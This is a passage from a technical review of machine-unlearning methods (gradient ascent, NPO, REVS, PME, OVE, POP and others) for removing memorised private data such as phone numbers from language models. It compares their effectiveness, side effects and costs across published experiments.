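A sequence counts as forgotten once its extraction likelihood and memorisation accuracy are no higher than their averages on text the model never trained on. These averages come from 10,000 sequences in a held-back part of the Pile. For the largest model tested, they were 5.5 per cent for extraction likelihood and 34.0 per cent for memorisation accuracy. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) explains that a test needs unseen text for comparison because models can produce some text correctly without having memorised it.

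However, the same work calls for unseen text of a comparable kind, and a Pile average is a poor match for a phone number. The average comes from prose, code and legal text, in which a third of the tokens are easy to predict, while a model guessing at digits gets about a tenth of them right. A model could therefore predict three of the woman's ten digits, three times as many as by guessing, and still pass the accuracy test.

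Runs of ten tokens are also too long to test whether a model has memorized a phone number. Many models group several digits into one token, so a phone number takes up fewer than ten. A model could write the number correctly and still score zero because the words around it differed. The researchers checked only the average score for a batch of sequences, so one sequence could remain extractable. The exposure score, which ranks a number among all the others the model could have learned, would be a stricter test.

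### Forgetting 32 sequences

The experiments used three GPT-Neo models, which are open models trained on the Pile, with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion weights. The targets came from a public challenge that supplies 15,000 sequences of 200 tokens, all fairly easy to extract from these models. Jang and colleagues drew 32 sequences at random and ran gradient ascent on them together until the averages across the 32 fell below both thresholds. They did this for five draws and averaged the results.

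| | 125 million weights | 1.3 billion weights | 2.7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes over the 32 sequences | 17.2 | 13.8 | 10.8 |
| Extraction likelihood (%) | 30.9 → 1.0 | 67.6 → 1.9 | 70.4 → 1.6 |
| Memorisation accuracy (%) | 77.4 → 27.4 | 92.2 → 30.4 | 93.4 → 31.0 |
| Average accuracy on nine benchmarks (%) | 43.4 → 39.9 | 49.8 → 49.7 | 52.3 → 51.9 |
| Average score on four dialogue tasks | 9.4 → 2.6 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 11.5 → 11.1 |
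| Perplexity on the Pile (lower is better) | 17.8 → 577.6 | 11.5 → 15.8 | 10.4 → 17.9 |

Extraction fell sharply at every model size. In one example, before unlearning, the 1.3-billion-weight model completed a publisher's list of office addresses perfectly from the first 100 tokens. After unlearning, it reproduced about 3 per cent of the rest and then produced nonsense.

The smallest model was badly damaged. Its dialogue score fell by almost three-quarters, and its perplexity rose more than thirtyfold. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among.

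The two larger models kept their benchmark scores, which fits the conclusion in Saha and Sinha's review that unlearning does minimal harm. But unlearning made the largest model worse at predicting text. On the Pile, it did about as badly as the smallest model had before unlearning. Its perplexity on Wikipedia articles rose less, from 16.2 to 21.1. Jang and colleagues suggest that ascent spreads probability more evenly over the vocabulary but seldom changes the model's top choice, so most benchmark answers stay the same. That is plausible, but a chatbot that samples from those probabilities would probably write worse text.

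Much of the damage came late in unlearning. After 5.4 passes, the largest model had an extraction likelihood of 13.0 per cent and a perplexity of only 11.3. Another 5.4 passes lowered the extraction likelihood to 1.6 per cent but raised the perplexity to 17.9.

Results also varied widely around these averages, depending on which sequences were drawn. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the smallest model scored 37.6 per cent before unlearning. It scored 45.6 per cent after unlearning one set of 32 sequences and 2.6 per cent after unlearning another. In a separate test on the 1.3-billion-weight model, unlearning eight passages from Enron emails lowered average benchmark accuracy by 0.4 points, while unlearning eight passages from patents lowered it by 4.5. *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based method* (2024) similarly reports that ascent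 removed text unlike the model's usual data with almost no loss of quality, but that removing typical text made the model worse.

This helps when unlearning phone numbers, which have little in common with ordinary prose. The sentence around the number may be typical, though, so it makes sense to apply gradient ascent only to the digits.

Forgetting 128 sequences at once reduced the largest model's average benchmark accuracy from 52.3 to about 44 per cent, but forgetting them in four successive groups avoided nearly all of that loss.

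### Where the 3.5 million comes from

Jang and colleagues used the $6ND$ formula for both sides of the cost comparison. For the largest model, unlearning processed 32 × 200 × 10.8 = 69,120 tokens. For retraining, they counted the 300 billion tokens used to pretrain a model of the same size from OPT, a family of open models from Meta. The number of weights cancels:

$$\frac{6N \times 300 \times 10^{9}}{6N \times 69{,}120} \approx 4.3 \text{ million}$$

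They give the figure of 3.5 million in a sentence about the 2.7-billion-weight model, but it matches their numbers for the 1.3-billion-weight one, which needed more passes. The row for the smallest model also contains an error. Its computation corresponds to 11.0 passes, the number that made GPT-Neo safer than OPT, but reaching the forgetting thresholds took 17.2, which gives a ratio of about 2.7 million. Neither error changes the order of magnitude.

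The ratio depends only on token counts, so it grows with the training corpus. For the Apertus run, which used 15 trillion tokens, it is about 217 million if the same number of passes is enough. At the speed and price assumed earlier, unlearning would take one chip 73 seconds and cost about five cents, compared with $11 million for pretraining. Larger models needed fewer passes in these experiments, but Apertus 70B has 26 times as many weights as the largest model tested, so the pattern may not hold for it.

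When the retraining job is small, the ratio is smaller and no longer matters. For the hospital with 50,000 patient notes, repeating the fine-tuning would process about 720 times as many tokens as unlearning 32 sequences. But unlearning would save less than $4, and repeating the fine-tuning without the notes to be removed eliminates their influence exactly.

*FAME* (2025) cites a separate estimate by Yao and colleagues (2024) that unlearning can be more than 100,000 times as efficient as retraining. These ratios depend heavily on the sizes of the training corpus and the text being removed, so one model's ratio is of little use for estimating another's.

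### How fair is the comparison?

OPT was also the privacy baseline, because its developers had removed near-duplicate documents from its training data. The 2.7-billion-weight OPT model had an extraction likelihood of 25.6 per cent on the target sequences, compared with 70.4 per cent for GPT-Neo before unlearning and 1.6 per cent afterwards. Jang and colleagues treat the gap between OPT and the original GPT-Neo as evidence that deduplication reduces extraction, but the two model families also differ in other ways.

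According to *OPT* (2022), the model's training corpus included only a subset of the Pile. *Dolma* (2024) lists the eight Pile collections that OPT's developers used, and the list omits GitHub code, Enron emails, court opinions, Books3 and PubMed Central articles. The challenge draws target sequences from all five of the omitted collections, so OPT may never have trained on many of the passages it failed to reproduce. The targets were also sequences that GPT-Neo was known to memorise, so almost any other model family would look safer on them. Deduplication therefore probably protected these sequences less than the comparison suggests, and unlearning's advantage on them may be larger.

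The comparison of computation, by contrast, is biased against deduplication, because it counts a whole pretraining run, which makes sense only once a model already exists. Deduplication also reduces extraction across the whole corpus, whereas unlearning covers 32 sequences already identified. Covering more sequences would still take relatively little computation. Unlearning all 15,000 in the challenge, in batches of 32, would take about 32 million tokens, some 9,000 times fewer than pretraining. But nobody has a complete list of what a model has memorised, and the damage to the model could build up.

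The ratio also leaves out the checking, which takes far more computation than the unlearning. A 200-token sequence has 190 cuts, so measuring its extraction likelihood means generating up to 20,000 tokens. At two FLOPs per weight per token, measuring all 32 sequences once takes about three times as much computation as the unlearning run. Setting the threshold on 10,000 unseen sequences takes nearly a thousand times as much as the run, though the developer needs to do this only once per model. *UNDIAL* (2024), which proposes another unlearning method, describes the full calculation as expensive and tests only every fortieth cut.

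Including the threshold and one check after every pass lowers the ratio from 4.3 million to a little over 4,000. For Apertus, it raises the cost from five cents to about $50. Evaluation also took longer than unlearning in *Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026). Gradient ascent on 40 questions and answers in a 1-billion-weight model took 3 seconds, and the evaluation took 85.

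Tuning adds to the cost. Jang and colleagues found that larger steps made the model forget faster but damaged it, while smaller ones failed to reach the threshold within ten passes. Shkabrii and colleagues tried about 2,400 settings for seven methods on eight tests, using models of up to 7 billion weights. This took roughly 2,000 chip-hours, an average of 36 chip-hours, or about $90, for each method on each test. A 70-billion-weight model would cost more to tune, and the developer would have to repeat the usual release tests on the changed model. The total could easily reach thousands of dollars, which is still a tiny fraction of $11 million.

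### Limiting the damage

Plain gradient ascent is hard to stop in time because its updates grow as the model forgets. If the model gives a token probability $q$, an ordinary training step raises the token's score in proportion to $1-q$, so the updates shrink as the model learns. Gradient ascent lowers the score in the same proportion. The factor $1-q$ is only 0.01 when $q$ is 0.99, but it approaches 1 as the model stops predicting the token. The weights therefore keep changing quickly after the text is gone, until the model writes gibberish. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) explains this failure and calls it catastrophic collapse.

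One test of gradient ascent used TOFU, a benchmark with 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Testers fine-tune a model on all the authors, make it forget some of them, and compare it with a model fine-tuned only on the rest. When a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 had to forget two authors, gradient ascent brought it closest to the comparison model at the sixth step, after which the match rapidly got worse. The best stopping point varied from case to case with no clear pattern.

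One remedy is to train on text the model should keep, the retain set, at the same time:

$$\min_\theta \; c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} - (1-c)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}$$

In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), $c = 0$ gives plain ascent, $c = 1$ gives ordinary training on the kept text, and $c = 0.5$ gives the usual mixture, known as gradient difference. A version that adjusts $c$ during the run kept 40 per cent more of the model's general ability on TOFU than standard gradient difference did. Other versions penalise changes in the model's predictions on the kept text, measured by KL divergence. In a privacy case, the kept text needs care because further training on pages with other people's phone numbers could make the model memorise those numbers more strongly.

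Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, changes the forgetting term itself. Zhang and colleagues replace the loss on the forgotten text with

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(x) = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\!\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right), \qquad r = \frac{\pi_\theta(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

where $\pi_\theta(x)$ and $\pi_0(x)$ are the probabilities that the current and original models give the sequence, and $\beta$ is a setting. Minimising this is the same as gradient ascent with each step multiplied by

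$$w = \frac{2r^{\beta}}{1 + r^{\beta}}$$

The push weakens towards zero as the model's probability for the woman's full number falls. At the start $r = 1$ and $w = 1$. If the probability starts at 90 per cent and $\beta$ is 0.1, the value used in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025), $w$ is 0.18 by the time the probability has fallen to one in ten billion, and 0.02 after it falls by another factor of ten billion.

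Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified mathematical setting, gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO moves them only in proportion to the logarithm of that number. On TOFU, when the model had to forget a tenth of the authors, only NPO with a retain term passed the statistical test of similarity to the retrained model while keeping most of the model's abilities.

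However, NPO only slows the collapse. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang, 2026) compared several methods on MUSE, a benchmark in which 7-billion-weight models have to forget BBC news articles or Harry Potter books, and timed each method on a single H100 chip. In the table, "copying" is how closely the model's continuations match the removed passages, and "kept" is how well it answers questions about text it should retain. Both are scored out of 100.

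| Method | News: copying | News: kept | News: seconds | Books: copying | Books: kept | Books: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.3 | 54.9 | – | 99.7 | 69.1 | – |
| Retrained without the text | 20.3 | 55.3 | – | 14.5 | 68.7 | – |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 183 | 0 | 0 | 290 |
| Ascent with a retain term | 0.3 | 34.4 | 2,518 | 0 | 41.2 | 572 |
| NPO | 0 | 0 | 228 | 0 | 0 | 355 |
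| NPO with a KL term | 6.3 | 44.4 | 4,063 | 0 | 67.7 | 2,570 |
| Margin self-correction | 1.1 | 23.1 | 139 | 0.9 | 65.3 | 65 |

Without a retain term, both ascent and NPO made the model unusable. NPO with a KL term preserved almost all of the knowledge the model was meant to keep on the books test, and about four-fifths on the news test. Every method suppressed the text more than retraining without it would have, leaving a model that copied less of it than the retrained one. Margin self-correction, the researchers' own method, stops automatically once the tokens to be forgotten no longer rank clearly above the model's alternatives. This made it by far the fastest, but on the news test it lost more than half of the knowledge it was meant to keep.

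The zeros for plain ascent partly reflect the settings, since Di Gennaro and colleagues ran each method for a fixed number of passes. Shkabrii and colleagues tried many step sizes for gradient ascent on the same news benchmark, and could reduce copying to the retrained model's level while keeping 83 per cent of the original model's score on kept text. Tuning can therefore determine whether ascent produces a useless model or a fairly good one, and the headline ratio doesn't include it. Facts were harder to remove than wording. With every method they tested, the model lost at least a third of its score on kept text before it answered questions about the removed articles as poorly as the retrained model did.

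These safer objectives add little to the total cost. In the timings by Shkabrii and colleagues, adding a retain term made each pass or step take 1.6 to 2.2 times as long as with plain ascent, because the model has to process the kept text too. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* allows methods with a retain set half as many passes for the same reason. NPO took roughly three to five times as long as ascent. It also usually keeps a frozen copy of the original model in memory. For a 70-billion-weight model, the two copies take about 280 gigabytes, which is more than three 80-gigabyte chips can hold. Safer methods may also need more passes, but even the slowest run in the table took 68 minutes and would cost less than $3.

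Newer methods depart further from plain ascent. *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?* (2026) proposes unlearning with ordinary descent alone. Shkabrii and colleagues developed PINT, which changes the model's internal representation of a passage so that it carries less information about the next token. A 70-billion-weight Llama 3 correctly answered 53.0 per cent of questions about hazardous cybersecurity knowledge before PINT and 27.6 per cent after. Guessing would score 25 per cent. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell by only 0.2 points. Unlearning can evidently work on a model the size of Apertus, although testing knowledge of a whole subject with multiple-choice questions is different from testing whether a model has forgotten one memorised number.

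The same researchers also checked whether removed training examples left traces, since a model can stop writing out a phone number and still show signs of having trained on it. They used a 2.7-billion-weight model whose developers had added random noise to some sequences during pretraining. A statistical test can detect whether a model trained on a particular piece of noise. PINT made the noise undetectable while the model kept 91 per cent of its original performance at predicting text. The best of six older methods, including gradient ascent and NPO, kept 63 per cent when it made the noise undetectable.

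## How do methods that edit selected weights remove a sequence?

Gradient ascent can change every weight in a model, including the many that have little to do with the woman's number. Targeted weight editing tries to change only the weights that contribute most to producing it. *The Tokens Remember* (2026) describes two stages that these methods share. The developer looks for the parts of the model that most raise the probability of the sensitive tokens, then changes those parts. Afterwards, the developer checks whether the model still produces the sequence and whether its behavior on unrelated text has changed.

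Researchers designed most earlier editing methods to correct facts, such as the name of the president after a new one takes office, by replacing the old answer with a new one. Removing a phone number doesn't require a replacement, because the edit only has to make the correct digits improbable.

### Finding the weights that favour a token

Most of these methods edit the feed-forward blocks, which make up a large part of every layer. A feed-forward block contains thousands of neurons. For a given prompt, neuron $i$ computes one number, its activation $a_i$, and multiplies it by a fixed list of weights, its output vector $\mathbf{v}_i$. The block adds up the results:

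$$\text{block output} = \sum_i a_i \mathbf{v}_i$$

Each layer adds its output to a running total, the hidden state. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by a table $U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, and the token with the highest score is the most probable next token.

Because all layers add to the same total, $U$ can also be used to interpret the outputs of earlier layers. Multiplying a block's output or a single neuron's output vector by $U$ gives a rough ranking of the tokens it promotes. If "555" ranks third for some layer, that layer is pushing the model towards writing "555".

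Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov (2024), in *REVS*, turned this into a removal method. They target only the two rarest tokens in each sequence, since nobody can reconstruct the whole sequence without them. In the made-up address lewis.david@email.com, these are "wis" and "avid". The program takes a prompt that makes the model produce the address and, for each target token, goes through the layers:

1. It ranks the token in the block's output and skips the layer unless the token is near the top. For Llama 3 8B, the cut-off was around rank 750 in a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens.
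2. Among the 1,000 neurons with the strongest activations, it picks the one whose output vector favours the token most.
3. It multiplies that output vector by $U$, replaces the token's score with a low one, starting at −10, and converts the scores back into an output vector. The conversion is inexact, so it adjusts the score and repeats until the token ranks around 105,000th for that neuron.
4. It ranks the token in the block's output again. If the token is still too near the top, it edits another neuron, up to a limit of 45 per layer for email addresses.

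Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, and each neuron's output vector has 4,096 weights. Even if the program edits 45 neurons in every layer, it changes only 5.9 million weights for one token, or 0.07 per cent of the model.

### REVS on real email addresses

The test data came from the same public challenge that Jang and colleagues used. Ashuach and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B reproduced 205 email addresses and 203 long web addresses from it exactly, and that the 6-billion-weight GPT-J reproduced 288 email addresses. Llama reproduced none of the data's 357 phone numbers. To test REVS on numbers, the researchers fine-tuned the models on 200 sentences containing invented social security numbers.

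In each trial with real data, the method had to remove 50 addresses and leave the others intact. A target token's score is its rank among the model's most probable tokens, capped at 100. An address's score is the higher of its two target tokens' scores. The table compares REVS on Llama with the best alternative, gradient ascent on the feed-forward output weights with a limit on how far each weight can move. "Others kept" is the percentage of the remaining sequences that the model still reproduced.

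| | REVS: removal score | REVS: others kept | Limited ascent: removal score | Limited ascent: others kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 59.7 | 65.7 | 53.0 | 49.3 |
| Web addresses | 78.2 | 30.9 | 59.1 | 18.6 |
| Invented social security numbers | 98.9 | 82.2 | 63.9 | 24.3 |

REVS did better on both measures in all three tests, but removing 50 real email addresses still disrupted about a third of the others. The edits therefore affect text that nobody selected, though a developer might be glad to lose these addresses because they are private too. The removal score is also an average, so individual addresses can remain easy to extract even when the score is high. Results also depend on the model. On GPT-J, REVS scored 97.2 for removing email addresses and kept 69.0 per cent of the others.

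Llama's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, but its score on arithmetic problems fell from 47.8 to 44.2 after the removal of social security numbers, possibly because the edits had lowered the ranks of number tokens. Removing phone numbers could have a similar effect, and Ashuach and colleagues list numeric data among the areas that need more work.

The woman's number follows different text on each of her four pages, so an edit made with one prompt should also work with the others. The researchers tested this by placing each invented number after five different prompts and editing with only one of them. The removal score was moderately lower on the other four prompts, at 89.7, than on the one used for editing, at 98.9. After an edit, the model usually writes a plausible alternative, so it could replace a phone number with somebody else's.

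People with access to the weights can look for traces of the removed text inside the model. Ashuach and colleagues tested this by multiplying the hidden state at every layer by $U$ and checking whether the target token ranked near the top or bottom at any layer. They also looked for tokens whose scores changed sharply between layers, and tried inserting spaces into the prompt. Against the three attacks combined, REVS had a resistance score of 72.0 for email addresses, about the same as the best alternative at 72.8. It did clearly better on web addresses, at 82.8 against 56.7. However, the unedited model already scored 91 against the attack that looks for sharp changes, so including that attack raises every method's combined score.

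In the email test, REVS took 39 minutes on one chip. If that covers one set of 50 addresses, each took about 47 seconds and cost about 3 cents at the $2.50 per chip-hour assumed earlier. Limited ascent took 8 minutes on four chips, or 32 chip-minutes. REVS needs less memory because it computes no gradients, but it saves no computing time, so the case for using it depends on its precision.

### Does it matter which neurons the developer edits?

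An older method simply switches the chosen neurons off. Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DEPN*, score each neuron by raising its activation from zero to its normal value $a$ in 20 steps and measuring how strongly the probability $P$ of the private text responds:

$$\text{score} = \frac{a}{20}\sum_{j=1}^{20} \frac{\partial P}{\partial a}\Big|_{\frac{j}{20}a}$$

They then set the activations of the highest-scoring neurons to zero. To handle several texts at once, they select neurons by a vote across the texts, based on the neurons' scores for each text.

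The experiments used BERT, an early language model that fills in blanks, fine-tuned on Enron emails. Switching off 200 neurons lowered the average exposure of 20 phone numbers from 15.7 to 9.8, so an attacker would need about 60 times as many guesses. It barely affected the model's predictions on other emails. But the phone numbers had an exposure of only 1.6 in a BERT model that had never seen the emails, so most of the risk from training remained.

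Switching off 200 random neurons also lowered exposure, from 15.5 to 12.5, so more than half of the benefit came from general damage to the model. The protection depended on the prompt. For phone numbers that followed "Contact me at" in training, exposure fell from 12.5 to 9.8 when the prompt used the same phrase, but only from 13.4 to 13.0 when the prompt was "My phone number is".

Choosing the right neurons mattered more for REVS. On GPT-J's email addresses, random selection scored zero on a measure that combines removing the target sequences with keeping others. Choosing by activation alone scored 68.8, and the full REVS procedure scored 75.2. Switching neurons off completely scored at most 14.3. A neuron that helps produce one address usually also contributes to other text, and switching it off removes all its contributions.

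A successful edit doesn't prove that the developer found where the model stores the text, and nobody knows the true location in an ordinary model. *LACUNA* (2026) addresses this with test models trained to store invented personal details in known weights, so researchers can check whether an unlearning method changes those weights.

### Spreading the change across layers

*Private Memorization Editing* (PME; Ruzzetti, Xompero and colleagues, 2025) edits every layer so that the model outputs "phone_number" in place of a memorised phone number. It finds a final hidden state that would produce the replacement, then divides the required change among the layers according to how much each contributed to the original output.

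Each layer's update has a direct formula:

$$\Delta = (V^{*} - V)\,K^{\top}\left(K_0K_0^{\top} + KK^{\top}\right)^{-1}$$

$K$ holds the neuron activations for the private prompts, $V$ holds the block's current outputs for those prompts, and $V^{*}$ holds the outputs it should give instead. $K_0$ holds the activations for ordinary Wikipedia text, and including it makes the update smaller in the directions of those activations.

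Ruzzetti and colleagues tested PME on real phone numbers from the Pile. Given the 200 tokens before each number, GPT-J reproduced 161 phone numbers before editing and five afterward. The number of email addresses it reproduced fell from 537 to none. PME was less effective on web addresses in the smallest model, a GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion weights, which still reproduced 16 of 75.

Using PME to edit all the leaked items in GPT-J together reduced the number of leaks across three prompt lengths from more than 2,000 to five. (The paper's tables give two starting totals, 2,655 and 2,179.) Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 10.88 to 10.89. MEMIT, an older fact-editing method, left only one of the 161 phone numbers leaking, fewer than PME, but changed the model's ordinary writing more.

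This evidence is the most relevant to the woman's case because it concerns phone numbers that models memorised in pretraining. The developer would need the text before her number on each page, which only someone who still has the training data can get. The tests after editing also covered only the model's most probable continuation, so a user who samples many answers might still get a number that the tests counted as removed.

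### Fewer edits and harder tests

Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) show the size of that gap in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, a successor to REVS. They searched for 20-token passages that the 7-billion-weight OLMo had memorised. They found 6,831 candidates by giving the model the correct text before each token, but it reproduced only 634 of them when it had to write them unaided.

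After REVS edits, the model's most probable continuation still closely matched 12.6 per cent of those passages. When the researchers generated 21 continuations in different ways, at least one closely matched for 32.0 per cent of the passages. A developer who checks only the most probable continuation could therefore miss more than half of the failures.

Their own method, OVE, changes an output vector by

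$$\Delta\mathbf{v} = \delta\,(U^{\top}U)^{-1}\mathbf{u}_t$$

where $\mathbf{u}_t$ is the target token's row of $U$ and $\delta$ is the requested change in its score. Among all possible changes to the vector, this comes closest to changing that score and leaving the others alone. The conversion step in REVS moves the vector in essentially the same direction. OVE differs mainly in how far it moves the vector and in which tokens it targets. It estimates how much each possible edit would suppress the passage relative to the size of the change, and makes the most efficient edits first.

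OVE left 24.5 per cent recoverable across the 21 continuations with at most five vector updates per passage, and 2.1 per cent with up to 20. REVS needed an average of 376 updates and left 32.0 per cent.

Five-update OVE caused more side effects than REVS, even though it made fewer updates. Hakimi and colleagues tested other sentences in which an edited token was the correct next word and the original model had predicted it. Five-update OVE spoiled 19.3 per cent of these predictions, compared with 4.1 per cent for REVS and 53.3 per cent for 20-update OVE. Removing a phone number could similarly damage predictions of other numbers that share a group of digits with it.

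REVS also left fewer passages recoverable than OVE on all three of the other models tested, so neither method is clearly better. The methods often failed on different passages, and at least one of four configurations (three of OVE and one of REVS) worked for 97 per cent of the passages. A developer with one important removal to make could try several edits on copies of the model and keep the best, though the researchers did not test this strategy.

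As with retraining, releasing an edited version of an open model is risky if people can compare the old and new weights. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) finds that the weight changes from such edits can reveal the data they were meant to erase.

### Approximating the retrained model

*Protecting Privacy Through Approximating Optimal Parameters for Sequence Unlearning in Language Models* (Lee, Rim and colleagues, 2024) describes POP, a method that can change all of a model's weights rather than only selected ones. It is meant to approximate the weights that retraining without the sequence would have produced.

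Suppose training used the sequence $x_n$ at step $n$. Leaving out the step size, the retrained weights are

$$\theta_{\text{retrained}} = \theta_{\text{original}} + \nabla\mathcal{L}(x_n;\theta_{n-1}) + \sum_{i>n}\big[\nabla\mathcal{L}(x_i;\theta_{i-1}) - \nabla\mathcal{L}(x_i;\theta^{*}_{i-1})\big]$$

where $\theta^{*}$ denotes the weights in a run without $x_n$. Gradient ascent approximates the single gradient after $\theta_{\text{original}}$ and ignores the sum, which corrects the later steps for the page's influence.

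Computing the sum would require repeating the training, so Lee and colleagues assume that only one training step followed $x_n$. They approximate the remaining correction by training the model to keep its original predictions on other text. In practice, POP therefore closely resembles the KL versions of gradient ascent already described.

The assumption is unrealistic for a page that the model saw early in a long training run, and the researchers did not compare POP with a retrained model. The derivation explains why retained data should help, but doesn't show that the resulting weights are close to optimal.

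POP preserved the model's abilities much better than plain ascent in one family of models, OPT. Removing 32 sequences from the 2.7-billion-weight OPT lowered its average accuracy on nine tests from 53.8 to 37.0 per cent with ascent and to 52.2 with POP. Its dialogue score fell from 13.7 to 1.2 with ascent and to 13.3 with POP. In the GPT-Neo model of the same size, both methods preserved nearly all of the original performance. Jang and colleagues tested their method on GPT-Neo, so their finding that forgetting does little damage to larger models may not apply to other models.

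Lee and colleagues also propose a stricter stopping test based on the average probability that the model gives to the correct tokens. A model can fail to choose the correct token but still give it a high probability, and repeated sampling would then reveal it. Adding this test reduces that risk, but its threshold, 49.6 per cent for the largest GPT-Neo, suits phone numbers as poorly as the thresholds that Jang and colleagues used.

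### What the methods need and cost

The published timings don't give a reliable estimate of how long one removal from a large model takes, because they come from different chips and cover different numbers of items. POP took about three hours on the larger models, but the $6ND$ formula suggests that the weight updates needed only minutes, so testing and data transfers probably took most of the time. DEPN reportedly took less than 5 per cent of the time for fine-tuning, but that figure doesn't compare it with pretraining. The main texts on PME and OVE describe the operations but don't include running times.

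None of these figures includes the cost of finding good settings, and the largest model tested is about a ninth the size of Apertus 70B. Even so, a removal would have to cost many thousands of times more than these figures to approach the cost of pretraining.

| Method | What the developer needs | Weights changed | Reported computation | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVS | Exact sequence and a prompt that produces it | Up to 0.07% per target token † | 39 minutes on one chip for the email test | 8 billion weights |
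| POP | Exact sequence and retained data, but no prompt | Potentially all | About 3 hours for 32 sequences | 2.7 billion |
| DEPN | Exact sequence and its context | Switches off 0.5% of feed-forward neurons for 20 numbers † | 46 or 95 minutes for 20 numbers (two tables differ) | About 340 million |
| PME | Exact sequence, the training text before it and a sample of ordinary text | All feed-forward output weights, about 31% of GPT-J † | One extra forward pass per item to measure layers, plus the edits | 6 billion |
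| OVE, five updates | Exact sequence and the text before it | Up to 0.0003% per passage † | Up to 5 vector updates per passage, no running time | 7 billion |

† Calculated from the number of neurons or vectors edited and the size of the model.

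## Do removals last, and can they be repeated many times?

A removal costs a few cents or dollars, so a developer could afford to run a separate edit for every request. Jang and colleagues, and later Saha and Sinha, recommend unlearning when small requests keep arriving. This only works if the model is still useful after hundreds of removals and the text removed early on stays removed.

### From four batches to three hundred requests

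In the test by Jang and colleagues described earlier, forgetting 128 sequences at once damaged the GPT-Neo models. In the worst of five draws, the largest model lost a third of its benchmark accuracy. Forgetting the sequences in four batches of 32 caused almost no loss. Earlier batches stayed forgotten, and later batches took much less training than the first. The researchers concluded that developers could keep applying the method whenever they needed it.

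Four batches are weak evidence for that conclusion. At the 1,200 requests a year assumed earlier, the 128 sequences tested would arrive in less than six weeks. The test also measured only benchmark accuracy, which can stay the same while a model gets worse at predicting text.

Later tests mostly had worse results. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) used their *MUSE* benchmark to test repeated removal, splitting 3.3 million tokens of BBC news into four requests and removing them one after another from a 7-billion-weight model. They tried gradient ascent, NPO, and versions of both that also used retained data. As requests accumulated, the model's knowledge of the articles it was meant to keep tended to fall sharply. But each request held about 0.8 million tokens, 125 times as many as one of the GPT-Neo batches, so the test is closer to a newspaper withdrawing its archive than to a person withdrawing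 a phone number.

*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports results for the same four requests. With SimNPO, a variant of NPO that needs no copy of the original model, the score for kept knowledge fell by 37 per cent between the first request and the fourth. When the researchers added a training term that separates the text to forget from the text to keep, the score fell by only 3 per cent. However, forgetting became weaker over the series, whereas it had become stronger with SimNPO alone. When they gave the extra term less weight, the score fell by 87 per cent.

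Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*, used much smaller requests, running five in a row that each covered two of TOFU's invented authors. Most such studies stop before ten requests, but Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *FIT to Forget*, went up to 300. They had first fine-tuned the models on the texts to be removed, which were invented personal details, imitation copyrighted passages and rumours.

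The table shows how much ability each model had lost by the end of the series. The tests measure ability in different ways, so only figures in the same row can be compared.

| Test | Weights | Requests | Gradient ascent | NPO or SimNPO | Method adapted to repeated removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jang and colleagues, nine benchmarks | 2.7 billion | 4 | almost none | – | – |
| *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, MUSE news (loss since first request) | 7 billion | 4 | – | 37% | 3% |
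| Belieni and colleagues, TOFU † | 1 billion | 5 | 73% | 17% | 11% |
| Belieni and colleagues, TOFU † | 3 billion | 5 | 66% | 32% | 14% |
| Xu and colleagues, arithmetic problems † | 8 billion | 300 | 100% | 14% | 3% |
| Xu and colleagues, arithmetic problems † | 14 billion | 300 | 100% | 32% | 12% |

† Calculated from the published scores.

Plain gradient ascent is unsuitable for a long series of removals. By the first measurement, after 60 requests, it had destroyed the 8-billion-weight model's performance on the text to be kept. Xu and colleagues' method, FIT, did far better. It skips passages that repeat earlier requests, chooses a harsher or gentler standard method for each request, and updates only the quarter of the layers that matter most for that request. After 300 requests, the 8-billion-weight model scored 65.6 per cent on a general knowledge test, compared with 66.0 for a model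 that had never trained on the removed texts. When the researchers used one fixed method for every request, the model's arithmetic score fell from 57.0 to 14.1.

FIT's forgetting also became less accurate over the series. Xu and colleagues measure it by comparing the model's average score on the removed texts, $F$, with the score $F_Q$ of the model that never trained on them:

$$\text{forget degree} = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \left|\frac{F}{F_Q} - 1\right|\right)$$

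A value of 1 is a perfect match, and forgetting too much or too little lowers the value. On the 8-billion-weight model, FIT scored 0.90 after 60 requests and 0.73 after 300.

The same experiment included PISCES, which edits a small set of weights. After 60 requests, PISCES had driven both measures to zero on both models, and after 300, the smaller model could not solve any arithmetic problems. This doesn't prove that REVS, PME and OVE would fail too, because they are different methods, but it gives a developer who plans to make hundreds of small edits reason to worry.

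ALKN, a method that changes a different set of weights for each request, did well in one test and badly in another. In the 300-request series, it preserved 97 per cent of the 8-billion-weight model's arithmetic score. In the tests by Belieni and colleagues, it left the 1-billion-weight model with less than 1 per cent of its original ability after five requests. The models, data and settings all differed, and both teams were comparing ALKN with their own competing method. A developer can't assume that a good published result will carry over to a new model.

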